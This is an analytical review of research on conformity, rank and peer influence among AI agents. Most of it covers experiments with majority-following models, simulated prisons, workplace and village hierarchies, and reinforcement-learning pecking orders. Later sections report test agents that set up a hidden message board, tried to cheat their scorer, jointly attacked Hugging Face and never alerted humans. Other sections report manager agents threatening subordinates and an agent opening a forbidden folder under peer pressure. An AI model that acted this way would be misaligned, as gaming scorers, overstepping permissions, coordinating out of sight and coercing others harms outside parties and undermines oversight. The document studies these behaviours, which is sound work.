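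The same mathematics can explain both the lasting and the temporary shifts. A group can settle at either of two points only if a rise in the share choosing an option can lead to an even larger rise in the share choosing it next. In De Marzo and colleagues' formula, this requires *β* above 1. Magistrali and Shani estimate that the equivalent figure for their agents is at most 0.90, although the margin of error extends above 1. Llama 3.1 8B also showed no lasting shift on the gender question.

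A third outcome is that the population fails to agree. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) concludes that stubborn agents divide a population rather than win it over. Making up to 10 percent of the agents stubborn moved the average opinion by at most 0.15, but the share of runs that ended in consensus fell from 100 percent to zero for Llama and from 91.4 to 70.4 percent for a Qwen model with seven billion parameters.

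### Why the formula does not reveal a motive

The formula of De Marzo and colleagues also describes a simple magnet, in which each atom tends to point the same way as the average of the others while heat disturbs it. The formula assumes only that each unit has two states and becomes more likely to take one as more of the others take it. The prediction doesn't depend on why the units behave this way, so the formula works for both language models and atoms, which have no desire to belong.

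An agent that weighs evidence can produce the same curve. The odds that an agent chooses the first option are e^(2*βm*). In a group of 50 with *β* = 1.5, each increase of one in that option's lead multiplies the odds by about 1.06. An agent would respond this way if it believed that each of the others was independently right 51.5 percent of the time. If it kept this belief in larger groups, the majority force would grow in proportion to group size. In the older models the force fell as groups grew, so they were not treating every entry as equally good evidence.

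Copying could also explain the curves. An agent that copied a random entry from the list would join a 60 percent majority 60 percent of the time. That would give a straight line, so the steeper curves rule out random copying. But a language model that repeats whatever is common in its prompt may well exaggerate the majority.

Much of the randomness in the agents' choices may come from the random names and their order in the list, which changed from one query to the next, rather than from sampling between replies. If the models were sampling between two replies whose scores differed in proportion to the majority's lead, raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1 should have cut the majority force to a fifth, but De Marzo and colleagues found almost no change.

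De Marzo and colleagues link the weaker majority force in larger groups to the social setting, because the models did not get much worse at simple counting as the lists grew longer. They also found that the most advanced models behaved much the same when the prompt said "people" instead of "friends". This is slight evidence that the models were not following a script about friendship, but the lists still described people with opinions. A better control would be to ask a model to choose between k and z after reading a list of part numbers marked with those letters. If the curve stayed the same, the majority force would measure how models continue lists.

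More capable models tend to follow the majority more closely in these experiments, whereas larger models yielded less to wrong answers in several experiments with scripted peers. Capable models would produce this pattern if they read the list more accurately and relied on it when they had no other information. A model with a social motive could also produce it, since agreeing about a meaningless letter has no downside.

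The spiral of silence theory holds that people with minority views keep quiet because they fear isolation. In *Spiral of Silence in Large Language Model Agents*, Zhong, Fang and colleagues note that this explanation does not apply directly to language models, and ask whether statistical text generation alone could produce the same pattern.

De Marzo and colleagues state in their preprint that they use human terms for convenience and do not mean that AI has a mind of its own. De Marzo told PsyPost that the minimal design captures "conformity in its purest form" (Dolan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*). The conformity is pure because nothing else influences the agents' choices, which also means they have no opinion of their own to give up. De Marzo also described following the majority as an ingredient of coordination, "not coordination itself",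 and cautioned that the results do not show whether agents can divide work or reason about one another's intentions.

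## Status hierarchies in simulated agent societies

In simulated agent societies, experimenters either assign ranks in the prompts or let them emerge as the agents interact. Deference to an assigned boss may show only that a model can play a subordinate. Ranks that emerge need another explanation, but it could be chance or a side effect of agents pursuing other goals. An agent that gave up, for example, points, goods or a right answer to gain rank, and got nothing else in return, would be better evidence of a wish for rank.

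### Guards and prisoners

In the Stanford Prison Experiment of 1971, college students played guards and prisoners in a mock prison until the researchers stopped the study because guards were abusing prisoners. Campedelli, Penzo and colleagues (2024), in *I Want to Break Free!*, based conversations between two language-model agents on this controversial study. One agent played a guard instructed to maintain order and control. The other played a prisoner who wanted either to get an extra hour in the prison yard or to escape.

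The researchers described the guard as abusive, as respectful or not at all, and the prisoner as rebellious, as peaceful or not at all. The guard sent ten messages and the prisoner nine, and human annotators judged whether the prisoner had reached its goal. Mixtral and Mistral, two of the five models, usually failed to keep up the conversation, for instance because the prisoner began to speak as the guard. The other three gave these results, in percent:

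| Model | Prisoner won yard time | Prisoner won escape | Prisoner with the escape goal never tried to persuade the guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 65.3 | 3.4 | 90.9 |
| Command R | 50.5 | 5.0 | 68.1 |
| Orca 2 | 23.0 | 6.5 | 47.9 |

The guard gave way to a modest request despite its rank. Campedelli and colleagues suggest that the prisoners rarely argued for escape because they implicitly recognised they were unlikely to succeed. A social script would also explain this, since prisoners in stories seldom ask a guard to let them out.

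The guard's personality affected both the prisoner's chances of success and the amount of toxic, harassing or violent language. Such language also appeared when the prompts specified no personality, and Campedelli and colleagues conclude that assigning the roles is enough to produce it. But the roles evoke a familiar kind of story, and half of the scenarios also told the agents that the Stanford experiment had inspired the study. Half warned them that the conversation might become toxic. The study included no conversations between equals, so it cannot separate the effect of rank from that of the prison setting. Neither agent could gain or lose rank, and the guard tried to keep control, as instructed.

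### Bosses and subordinates

Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, made a cleaner comparison by reversing the ranks while keeping the request the same. They used 14 pairs of roles, including principal and teacher, head chef and sous chef, and bishop and priest. They gave each agent a short description of a person in its role and capped each conversation at 10 to 15 turns. Human judges agreed that one person outranked the other in 96.5 percent of the pairs.

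In one test, an agent tried to change the other's mind on a topic such as health or finance, starting from arguments that people had used. In another, it made a request that a model should refuse, taken from a collection of unsafe prompts. These range in seriousness and include a request for a dirty joke. GPT-5 judged whether the persuasion had worked and whether the other agent had complied. The table gives the success rates in percent:

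| Model | Persuasion by subordinate | Persuasion by superior | Compliance with subordinate | Compliance with superior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5 | 26.6 | 7.0 | 9.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25.0 | 30.9 | 8.1 | 11.5 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 18.3 | 24.7 | 6.4 | 8.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.9 | 18.5 | 5.8 | 7.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.5 | 23.2 | 6.1 | 9.8 |
| GPT-5 | 15.7 | 18.2 | 5.2 | 7.4 |

Superiors were more persuasive and gained more compliance in every model, but by no more than 6.4 percentage points for persuasion and 3.7 for compliance. The compliance effect is larger in relative terms, since GPT-4.1 complied about 60 percent more often with a superior. Human annotators agreed with GPT-5's verdicts in only about 80 percent of cases, and GPT-5 may have been able to tell from the conversation which agent was the superior. Another table in the paper lists Llama 3.1 70B's compliance with superiors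 as 6.9 percent instead of 7.9, which would halve that model's compliance gap.

Reversing the ranks also changes the character who receives the request from a teacher to a principal, and a model may portray principals as stricter people. There is also no condition in which two teachers talk, so the results cannot show whether subordinates yield more than equals would or superiors yield less.

The agents' choice of pronouns is better evidence of imitation, because they had nothing obvious to gain from it. In human groups, leaders say "we" more often and "I" less often than others. Words such as "we" and "our" made up 3.66 percent of what GPT-4.1 agents said in the superior role and 2.94 percent of what they said in the subordinate role. Words such as "I" and "my" made up 1.66 percent for superiors and 2.32 percent for subordinates. GPT-5 showed the same pattern, and both Llama models showed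 it much more weakly. In Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates*, Vijjini said that models are "simply copying what's happening in the dynamics of the real conversation."

Vijjini and colleagues found that lower-ranking agents matched the other speaker's style slightly more on average, but the differences were not statistically significant. Science News nevertheless reports that lower-ranking agents were more likely to match the other speaker's style, as lower-ranking people are.

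The researchers also tried to remove the effects by defining them in the prompt and asking the agents not to show them. With this instruction, GPT-5's subordinates persuaded their superiors 1.6 percent of the time, and its superiors persuaded their subordinates 1.8 percent of the time. Both rates fell close to zero, so the gap between them almost disappeared. The instruction seems to have made the agents refuse nearly everyone rather than treat the ranks alike.

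Vijjini and colleagues attribute the persuasion and compliance effects mainly to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. They found that the gaps hardly differed between two versions of the same model, one trained on example conversations and the other also on preferred answers. However, both kinds of training are part of post-training, so the comparison does not show how a base model would behave. Model size had a larger effect, with the persuasion gap falling from 6.1 points in the 8B version of Llama 3.1 to 1.6 in the 70B version. The gap also shrank with size in the Qwen and Mistral families.

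### The same model as senior and junior

Barkett's master's thesis at Columbia University, *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), removed most of the role play. Two agents separately rated the sentiment of a film review. Each then learned the other's status and rating and could revise its own rating. Barkett counted how often an agent moved towards its partner's rating and called this deference.

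When both agents ran on GPT-4.1 nano, the one introduced as "senior expert and team leader" deferred in 24 percent of trials and the "junior trainee" in 59 percent. Barkett also paired GPT-4.1 nano with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and gave each of them high status in turn. The table shows deference in percent:

| Agent | Partner | With high status | With low status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | GPT-4.1 nano | 24 | 59 |
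| GPT-4.1 nano | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 37 | About 75 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4.1 nano | About 75 | 78 |

Barkett concludes that status creates a hierarchy between equally capable models, but that a difference in capability can override it, since both agents deferred about equally when GPT-3.5 Turbo had the higher status. The figures also allow the simpler explanation that the hierarchy disappeared because GPT-3.5 Turbo ignored the labels, whether or not either model recognised which was more capable. GPT-3.5 Turbo revised its ratings about three quarters of the time whatever its label, while the label changed GPT-4.1 nano's deference by 35 to 38 percentage points with either partner.

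"Expert" and "trainee" describe competence as well as rank, so an agent that weighs evidence should defer more to the expert. This overlap is part of the theory behind the design, expectation states theory, which the sociologist Joseph Berger and colleagues developed. It holds that people gain influence in a group when others expect them to perform well, and that features such as occupation or gender shape those expectations. Barkett warns that models might come to seek status, but the agents in this experiment could not change theirs.

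*Coercion and deception in AI to AI management*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares managers with peers. When a subordinate refused to comply, models from every developer except Anthropic escalated to threats. Presenting the two agents as manager and subordinate instead of as peers led to high levels of coercion in those models. Making threats to get a task done is a use of existing rank rather than an attempt to gain more. The manager framing also made models more likely to notice that they were in a test, so some may have been responding to the test.

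### Measuring a hierarchy

When ranks emerge, researchers first have to establish that there is a hierarchy. Biologists who study animals often use an index that H. G. Landau introduced in 1951. It starts from pairs. For each pair in a group of *N*, the observer records which one dominates the other, for example by winning most of their contests. If *vᵢ* is the number of others that individual *i* dominates, the index is

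*h* = 12/(*N*³ − *N*) · Σ(*vᵢ* − (*N* − 1)/2)²

The index is 1 when the group forms a straight line, in which the first dominates everyone, the second everyone but the first, and so on. It is 0 when all dominate equally many others. With four agents, the factor in front of the sum is 12/60, or 0.2, and the average number dominated is 1.5. In a straight line, the numbers are 3, 2, 1 and 0, so the squared differences from 1.5 add up to 5 and *h* is 1. Four agents can produce these patterns:

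| Pattern | Numbers dominated | *h* | Share of all possible outcomes (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A straight line | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 1.0 | 37.5 |
| One dominates all; the other three form a cycle | 3, 1, 1, 1 | 0.6 | 12.5 |
| Three form a cycle; all three dominate the fourth | 2, 2, 2, 0 | 0.6 | 12.5 |
| A cycle that runs through all four | 2, 2, 1, 1 | 0.2 | 37.5 |

In a cycle, A dominates B, B dominates C, and C dominates A. If coin tosses decided who dominates whom, four agents would form a perfect line, with no cycles, more than a third of the time, and *h* would average 0.6. A single group of four in a perfect line is therefore little evidence that anything other than chance produced the order. With six agents, chance would produce a perfect line only about 2 percent of the time (720 of 32,768 possible outcomes).

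The index requires contests between pairs of agents. Many simulations have none, so researchers often compare how much each agent influences the group instead. Chance produces inequality here too. Suppose a group of ten makes 30 decisions and each time follows one member at random. Each member leads three times on average, but it is more likely than not that someone leads at least six times. To distinguish a hierarchy from luck, researchers can check whether the same agents lead in both halves of a run.

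Even a stable ranking need not reflect ability or ambition. Suppose two identical agents each start with one point. In each round, the group follows one of them, chosen with probability equal to its share of the points, and that agent gains a point. The shares soon stabilize, but at levels that depend on the first few rounds. In half of long runs, one agent ends up with more than three quarters of the influence. An agent that happens to speak first may gain such a lead, as opening speakers did in some multi-agent debates. Comparing the two halves of a run would show that the ranking is stable, but researchers would need repeated runs to see that its order is arbitrary.

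### A pecking order without human text

Language models are trained on many descriptions of bosses, elders and kings. Agents that were not trained on text can show whether a hierarchy can form without such knowledge. In *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024) trained small neural networks by reinforcement learning, which makes a program more likely to repeat actions that earn points.

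The agents played Chicken, a game in which each of two players chooses "hawk" or "dove". These are the points for one player:

| | Other plays dove | Other plays hawk |
|---|---|---|
| Plays dove | 0 | −2 |
| Plays hawk | 5 | −10 |

Each player does best by choosing the opposite of the other's move. If the other player chooses hawk with probability *q*, playing hawk earns 5 − 15*q* on average and playing dove earns −2*q*, so dove is better once *q* exceeds 5/13, or about 38 percent. A small early difference can therefore become a fixed relationship, because an agent that happens to play hawk often enough teaches its opponent to yield, which makes playing hawk even more profitable.

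Rachum and colleagues put six agents in each population and paired them at random for every round. An agent saw only its opponent's number, from 0 to 5. The researchers counted one agent as dominating another if, when the two met, it played hawk at least 55 percentage points more often than the other did. All six agents used the same learning algorithm, and nothing in the rules favoured any of them.

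The 300 populations settled into 248 different hierarchies, of which only 17 contained a cycle. The other 231, or 93 percent, were linear rankings, compared with the 2 percent expected from coin tosses. Which agent ranked first was arbitrary. The number of different hierarchies was close to the roughly 246 expected if each population had drawn one of the 720 possible linear rankings at random.

The game explains why each pair settles on a dominant and a subordinate, but not why these relationships form a linear hierarchy. The hierarchy may arise because each agent uses a single network for all its opponents, so learning to play hawk against one may make it somewhat more hawkish towards the others. Animals show a similar winner effect, in which winning one fight makes an individual more likely to win the next.

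The hierarchy depended on agents recognising individual opponents, because an agent that cannot tell its opponents apart cannot dominate some and yield to others. When the researchers replaced more of the opponents' identifying numbers with random ones, the two agents in a pair behaved more alike.

Agents also enforced the order and passed it on. Each had learned to play hawk against its subordinates, so when a subordinate rebelled, both usually lost 10 points. To test transmission, the researchers replaced some of the agents with untrained ones, which took over their numbers. With two experienced agents and four newcomers, a median of 80 percent of the relationships among the newcomers matched the original hierarchy, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. The newcomers had never met the agents they replaced, but they could learn from how the experienced agents treated them. If both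 experienced agents yield to number 3 and attack number 5, number 3 learns to play hawk and number 5 learns not to, and they may carry these habits into their contests with each other.

Agents score higher on average when their hierarchy is settled. A dominant agent scores 5 and its subordinate −2, an average of 1.5. If both instead played hawk with a probability of 5/13, so that neither could do better by changing its strategy alone, each would average about −0.8. The subordinate would be better off, but it cannot bring this about alone, because it would lose another 8 points by fighting a dominant that plays hawk.

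An agent that plays hawk against a rebel loses 10 points when it could have lost 2. It plays hawk because doing so against this opponent has usually scored well, not because it wants to defend its rank. Each game lasts one round, the agent chooses before it knows what its opponent will do, and its training rewards only the points from that round. The agents therefore develop a ranking, enforce it and teach it to others without wanting rank, following a script or understanding what a hierarchy is.

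Rachum and colleagues compare their agents' hierarchies with those of hens and mice. In groups of 12, both the mice and the agents were least likely to form cycles at the top and bottom of the order. The researchers chose the learning rate that made the agents most resemble the mice, so the match is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be.

### Families in a simulated village

In *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for emergent authority in a more elaborate setting. They tested the sociologist Fei Xiaotong's theory that Chinese rural society is organized as circles of obligation around each person that weaken with social distance. They asked whether this order can arise without rules specific to Chinese culture.

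The simulation has 18 agents running on DeepSeek-V3. Twelve belong to two families of six, and the other six have no family ties. In each of 30 rounds, the software groups the agents into communities, mainly by how much they trust one another. Members may make speeches and propose how they and up to three others should divide their labour among three resources. Each agent then decides how to divide its own labour. The community pools what its members produce and distributes it according to their preferences.

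The prompts contain a good deal of social theory, although nobody tells the agents about Fei's theory or names a leader. After each round, every agent rates the others' actions on five scales, including how much respect the action showed and how far the actor was trying to command, negotiate or submit. The agent then passes moral judgment on the others, revises its trust in each on a scale from 1 to 5, and writes down its beliefs, desires and intentions. The prompt for intentions reminds it of its allies, adversaries and perceived social position, and asks which agents it will target or engage. The researchers also set the family memberships, initial trust levels and a minimum level of protection for kin.

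An agent's authority score measures how closely other agents' final actions match what it proposed to them. If it suggests that a neighbour put 60 percent of its labour into one resource and 40 percent into another, and the neighbour does exactly that, the score is close to 1. The score falls towards 0 as the neighbour's action moves further from the proposal. An agent that proposes nothing to others scores 0.

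This measure cannot distinguish influence from a good guess. When an agent suggests that another agent produce a resource it is skilled at producing, the second agent may have planned to do so anyway. To detect influence, researchers could ask agents for their plans before showing them the proposals, or rerun the same decision without the proposals.

Authority remained unequal throughout the 30 rounds. The number of proposals an agent made was the strongest predictor of its authority. An increase of one standard deviation in proposals went with an increase of 0.82 standard deviations in authority when all groups had the same skills, and 0.78 when each group specialised in a different resource. Trust, accumulated wealth and the complexity of an agent's speeches added little to the prediction. Ji and colleagues conclude that agents gain authority by setting the agenda. But part of this association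 comes from how authority is defined, because an agent that makes no proposals to others automatically has no authority.

A hierarchy also requires a stable ranking, and authority can be unequal in every round even if different agents are at the top each time. When Ji and colleagues predicted an agent's authority from several of its characteristics, its past authority had no significant effect, even before they took its proposals into account. The agents may therefore have had unequal influence without forming a hierarchy.

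### What the families and the theory contribute

Family ties affected who tried to influence whom. When agents had equal skills, 34.2 percent of proposals stayed within a family, 34.3 percent went from family members to unaligned agents, and 6.9 percent went from one family to the other. The agents knew their families and began with different levels of trust, so this pattern extends a division the researchers had built in.

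Ji and colleagues also report a core and a periphery. With equal skills, members of the first family accumulated an average of 51.0 units of utility, a measure of how well an agent's goods meet its preferences. Members of the second family averaged 42.4 and unaligned agents 42.9. But the two families were also the same size, so belonging to a family cannot explain why one did better. Random differences in preferences, the order in which the agents acted or an early advantage are more likely explanations.

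When Ji and colleagues removed the emotional ratings, moral judgments and trust levels, the share of proposals that agents made to themselves rose from 56 to 86 percent, and average authority fell from 0.186 to 0.056. In Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, authority fell from 0.382 to 0.234. They take this as evidence that the social order comes from their architecture and not from habits that the models acquired in post-training. The result does show that the architecture matters, but the psychological modules prompt agents to consider respect, commands, loyalty and blame, so a model may simply continue the kind of village story in which these things matter. The fall in authority also partly reflects how the researchers define it, since agents that stop proposing to others score zero.

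Replications with other models would help to show whether the results are peculiar to DeepSeek-V3. But in the comparison with the stripped-down version, the values for GPT-4o-mini are identical to those for DeepSeek-V3 on all the main behavioural measures. Separate simulations with different models are unlikely to produce identical values, so the tables may contain an error. The effect of trust within families on authority also varies, from a strong and significant 0.603 in the main analysis to an insignificant 0.070 in the comparison between models.

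Agents in the village could seek authority without giving anything up, because making a proposal used none of their goods and the rule for sharing goods did not depend on whose proposals the others followed. Ji and colleagues call the agents that made many proposals hawks, but proposing is also the obvious way to follow the prompt's instruction to coordinate with the community. Repeated proposals would be better evidence of a wish to lead if each one had required the proposer to give up some goods for no material return.

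### Sovereigns and regulars

An earlier simulation, *Artificial Leviathan* (2024) by Gordon Dai and colleagues, takes its title from Thomas Hobbes, who argued that people would escape a war of all against all by submitting to a sovereign. Ji and colleagues cite it as an example of language-model agents reproducing the formation of a social contract. Models have very probably learned Hobbes's argument from their training text, so agents that accept a sovereign may be acting it out. They may also submit because they find that it protects them, as the subordinates in Chicken did. Changing the rules so that submission brings no safety would help show which explanation is right. Either way, an agent can become sovereign without seeking the position, because others submit to it.

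Agents can also take on different roles without forming ranks. In the El Farol problem, everyone wants to go to a bar, but only if it is not too crowded. Takata, Masumori and Ikegami gave a version of this problem to language-model agents in *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025). A group can solve it by dividing into regulars and people who stay at home. The regulars then get more of what everyone wants, which could count as a hierarchy of resources. They would have higher status only if the others stayed away out of deference, and attendance alone cannot show this, because someone with no interest in rank would also avoid a full bar.

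## Peer influence among agents doing real tasks

In most of the experiments above, researchers built the group and wrote a prompt about it. Agents can also meet while working on tasks that have nothing to do with groups. In July 2026, hundreds of agents that OpenAI was testing joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, after finding a way to write to one another. Their task included no instruction to cooperate, and their actions affected real systems outside the test.

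### A message board nobody planned

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software. OpenAI meant to keep them isolated from one another. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks are impossible. Many agents given such tasks looked for a way to cheat the automated scorer, and some found they could leave messages in a shared storage system.

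METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs the events of 8 to 13 July. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' chains of thought. They could not read every transcript, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, to search and summarise them. The model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and the investigators warn that it may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated.

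About 1,200 agents used the main board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. Among the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, participation rose from about 20 percent to over 90 percent in less than a day, after one agent showed that a method worked.

### Names, norms and leaders

Agents called one another "peers" and the whole group the "collective" or the "swarm". Soffer and colleagues, who mention the incident in their introduction, interpret this language as a sign of a shared group identity and strong pressure to follow the group's norms. The words alone are weak evidence of such an identity, because they are also ordinary terms for programs running in parallel. About 95 percent of the agents ran on the same internal research model, so they could easily have chosen the same words independently.

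The norms are better documented. An agent could write HOLD to ask others to leave something alone, or VETO to object to a plan. In one team, a shared file disappeared and the agent responsible for it did not reply. A teammate hesitated to replace the file, looked up what the team had done in a similar case, announced a countdown and acted only when nobody objected. The responsible agent later thanked it. Other agents ignored the rules, and one gave its peers only about 40 seconds to veto a riskier plan. Another noticed that many agents were violating a hold but respected it anyway.

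Some conventions spread by imitation. On 9 July, one agent created a personal mailbox on the board, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently independently, because the main list of messages had grown too long. After a third agent set up an inbox, a fourth inspected it and copied the idea, reasoning that an inbox would be shorter than the full list, which was a practical reason it could check. The repeated invention also shows that agents running on the same model may behave alike without influencing one another.

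One agent became the main coordinator. It had inherited the notes of the agent that founded the board and had a much larger budget left. While active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. Its share fell from about 20 percent of assignments on 9 July to about 5 percent on 11 July, when other agents were directing the attack. This influence was emergent but too brief to count as a stable ranking. The coordinator's information and budget may explain the influence without any deference to rank.

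### Sacrifice and dissent

Some of the group's experiments were likely to make the agent that ran them fail its own task. Coordinators looked for volunteers among agents that had little budget left or believed they had already failed. Many believed this because they had worked out the answer in a forbidden way and assumed a scorer would find this in their transcripts, but OpenAI ran no such check.

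One agent promised to take part, reasoning that "We should obey collective," but then tried to postpone. A peer replied that the agent had no score left to lose, that the result would help hundreds of others, and that it should "please honor commit". The agent weighed its remaining budget against "continuity and fairness" and apparently went ahead. This resembles the obligation Deutsch and Gerard's students felt when their group was competing for a prize. The exchange is among the best evidence of normative influence in the incident, although the peer also gave reasons that an agent trying to help the group would accept.

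A wish for acceptance does not explain these sacrifices well, because an agent whose run had ended could not enjoy its peers' thanks or a better standing among them. Some agents remarked that they would never see the results they were producing for others. Helping others is also different from seeking their approval. OpenAI suggests in its technical report on the incident that the cooperation came from training. It had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and it believes that this generalised to improvised channels. Some agents used such channels during training, and the training then reinforced the behaviour.

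Agents often recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. METR describes one agent that refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious, and another that continued but avoided shutting down or deleting Hugging Face's machines. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none tried to.

Peers could also encourage restraint. One agent considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset, but worried that this might be social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get access. It asked the board to approve or veto the email. Another agent vetoed it, and the first dropped the plan.

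### "Peers doing it"

METR had GPT-5.6 Sol label the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons, and the investigators did not check the labels carefully.

| Reason for joining | Agents (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Gaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
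| Exploring opportunities | 44 |
| An assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping peers or returning a favour | 21 |

None of these labels means that an agent joined because others had. The 21 agents in the last row aimed to help, which is not the same as conforming.

One agent's chain of thought contains the clearest reference to the others' example. The agent noted that the exploit was outside the intended scope, then added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." It may have had a motive to act as its group did, and it may also have taken its peers' behaviour as evidence of what was permitted. It had already concluded that the instructions did not allow the exploit, but hundreds of agents doing the same thing undisturbed would suggest that nobody was enforcing those instructions. Other agents treated the board as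 an authority. One that had obtained credentials for a cloud service noted that there were no holds and that the board did not forbid using the credentials elsewhere.

The remark may also be an excuse. People often defend breaking a rule by saying that everyone else does, so a model that is going to continue anyway can easily say the same. If so, removing the peers would change the stated reason but not the action. If the agent took its peers' behaviour as evidence, learning that they had all been penalised should make it stop. If it wanted their acceptance, it should be less willing to continue when they could not see its actions.

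### The missing comparison

Observation shows how agents behave when their choices have consequences and no experimenter has asked them to act as part of a group, but not what the same agents would have done without peers. METR's transcripts come only from agents that used the board, who were not typical of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks (22 percent) have never been solved by any model, but these accounted for 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents with more room to reason were also more likely to take part.

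The agents on the board therefore tended to share a model, a task they could not solve and plenty of time, so they might have behaved similarly in isolation. OpenAI still lists messages from peers among the causes, along with impossible tasks and the models' persistence. The sudden rise in participation after one agent's success is evidence that the messages had an effect. But agents that read about a working method have a practical reason to try it, so the rise looks more like informational influence than normative influence.

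### Check Point's experiment

In October 2026, the security company Check Point published a controlled experiment inspired by the incident. Laurmaa, one of the company's research engineers, describes it in *AI agents fall for peer group pressure*. The article does not name the model tested, and it ends by promoting a Check Point product that blocks forbidden actions by agents.

The agent works in a finance team and has to write a report. The report requires a file from a folder that its instructions forbid it to open, so the right response is to say that it is blocked and ask for help. Before each step, it reads a board with updates from ten scripted teammates. The engineers adjusted the scenario so that the agent would break the rule about half the time. They ran two series with different baselines, given in the last column in percent:

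| What the teammates do | Agent opens the folder (percent) | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Insist that the restriction has been lifted | 11 | 33 |
| Argue that the benefits outweigh the costs | 9 | 33 |
| Ask the agent to return a favour | 17 | 33 |
| One teammate reverses its position | 48 | 33 |
| Four teammates reverse | 74 | 44 |
| Eight teammates reverse | 98 | 44 |

In a reversal, a teammate first says that it will respect the rule, then reports that it has reconsidered and opened the file. It gives no reason and does not ask the agent to do the same. Arguments therefore made the agent more likely to obey the rule, and examples made it less likely. The effect of a single reversal is less certain than the others because, at 15 points, it is not much larger than the 11-point gap between the two baselines. Laurmaa attributes that gap to randomness, but this is unlikely if each condition had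 hundreds of runs. The two series probably differed in some other way.

The result fits informational influence. The scenario included an unverified message that the restriction had been lifted. A teammate that first refuses and then opens the file seems to have learned something, perhaps that this message is true. Laurmaa also suggests that a reversal signals new information. A teammate that argues for breaking the rule is easier to recognise as applying pressure, which models may have learned to resist in post-training. The engineers could test this explanation by having the reversing teammates add that the restriction still applies. If the agent opened the folder in nearly every run even then, it could not be inferring permission from their behaviour.

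Copying may contribute to the violations, because when eight teammates reverse themselves, the prompt contains eight reports of opening the file. But repeated mentions of the act are not enough to raise violations, which fell when teammates insisted that the restriction had been lifted and claimed that several of them had read the file. A condition in which eight teammates open the file from the start would show whether the change of mind matters.

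The agent committed more than 400 violations after at least one reversal. It gave no reason for about 90 percent of them, and for the remaining 40 or so it cited the message about the lifted restriction. It never named a teammate as a reason. Many of these violations would have happened without reversals. Even with eight reversals, when the violation rate was 98 percent, the baseline rate of 44 percent would account for nearly half. The reversals caused the rest, but the agent's explanations did not show this.

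Laurmaa contrasts this silence with the remark about "peers doing it", which he describes as a public message. METR quotes the remark as part of an agent's chain of thought, so the contrast may only be between agents' reasoning and the explanations they give openly.

### Forums for agents

Moltbook, a Reddit-style discussion site meant for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Imitation and attention are easier to study there because its agents are not trying to break a rule or solve a shared problem.

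Attention on Moltbook is extremely unequal. *Let There Be Claws* (2026), an early network analysis, measures this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one member has everything. It was 0.601 for posts and 0.992 for upvotes, the value that would result if 0.8 percent of accounts shared all the upvotes equally and the rest had none. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) reports that the top tenth of agents received nearly half of all replies and other interactions.

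Accounts that joined early got far more attention than later ones. *Let There Be Claws* suggests that agents may have learned from their training text to defer to popular accounts. But early accounts had longer to collect votes, and a small lead can grow by chance if visible posts attract more votes.

Researchers disagree about whether Moltbook's agents influence one another. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that they posted more after receiving many upvotes, adopted the norms of particular communities and objected when others broke them. The increase in posting could reflect a wish for approval, or agents in a busy period may be more likely both to write a popular post and to keep posting. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes "interaction without influence", in which agents did not adapt what they wrote about to feedback or to the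 agents they talked to. It also found no lasting leaders. The two papers' findings are compatible if approval affects how much agents post but not what they write about. A lack of lasting leaders is also compatible with early accounts leading in total votes, if different accounts attract the most attention each week.

*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) examines whether the agents are holding real exchanges or only imitating the surface of social media. Human involvement makes this harder to determine. An agent's owner can choose its model and instructions, and may tell it to write more after a popular post. People may also have posted as agents. The security company Wiz found an exposed database with millions of API keys, which let software act through an account, and called Moltbook a network that "any human can control" (report cited in *Form Without Function*, 2026). There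 seems to be no reliable estimate of how many posts humans wrote or dictated.

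## Can these results tell a social motive from an imitated script?

Several models conformed more often in a named ballot than in a secret one, and some agents in the Hugging Face incident worsened their own chances for the sake of the group. People who want acceptance behave similarly. The models could have a social motive, or they could merely have learned how people with such a motive behave.

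### Two arguments from the same likeness

The argument for a motive has three premises:

1. People who want acceptance yield more when others watch them, when others will judge them and when the majority belongs to their own group.
2. Several models yield more under the same conditions, as Bito and colleagues and Soffer and colleagues found.
3. When two systems respond alike to the same changes, the best explanation is usually that they have similar causes.

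Conclusion: these models probably have something like a wish for acceptance.

The argument for a script also has three:

1. People with this wish wrote most of the text that models learn from, and much of it describes how such people behave.
2. A model that learns to predict this text also learns when people give way, including the effects of an audience, a judge and a familiar group.
3. Such a model would yield under these conditions even if it had no wish for acceptance.

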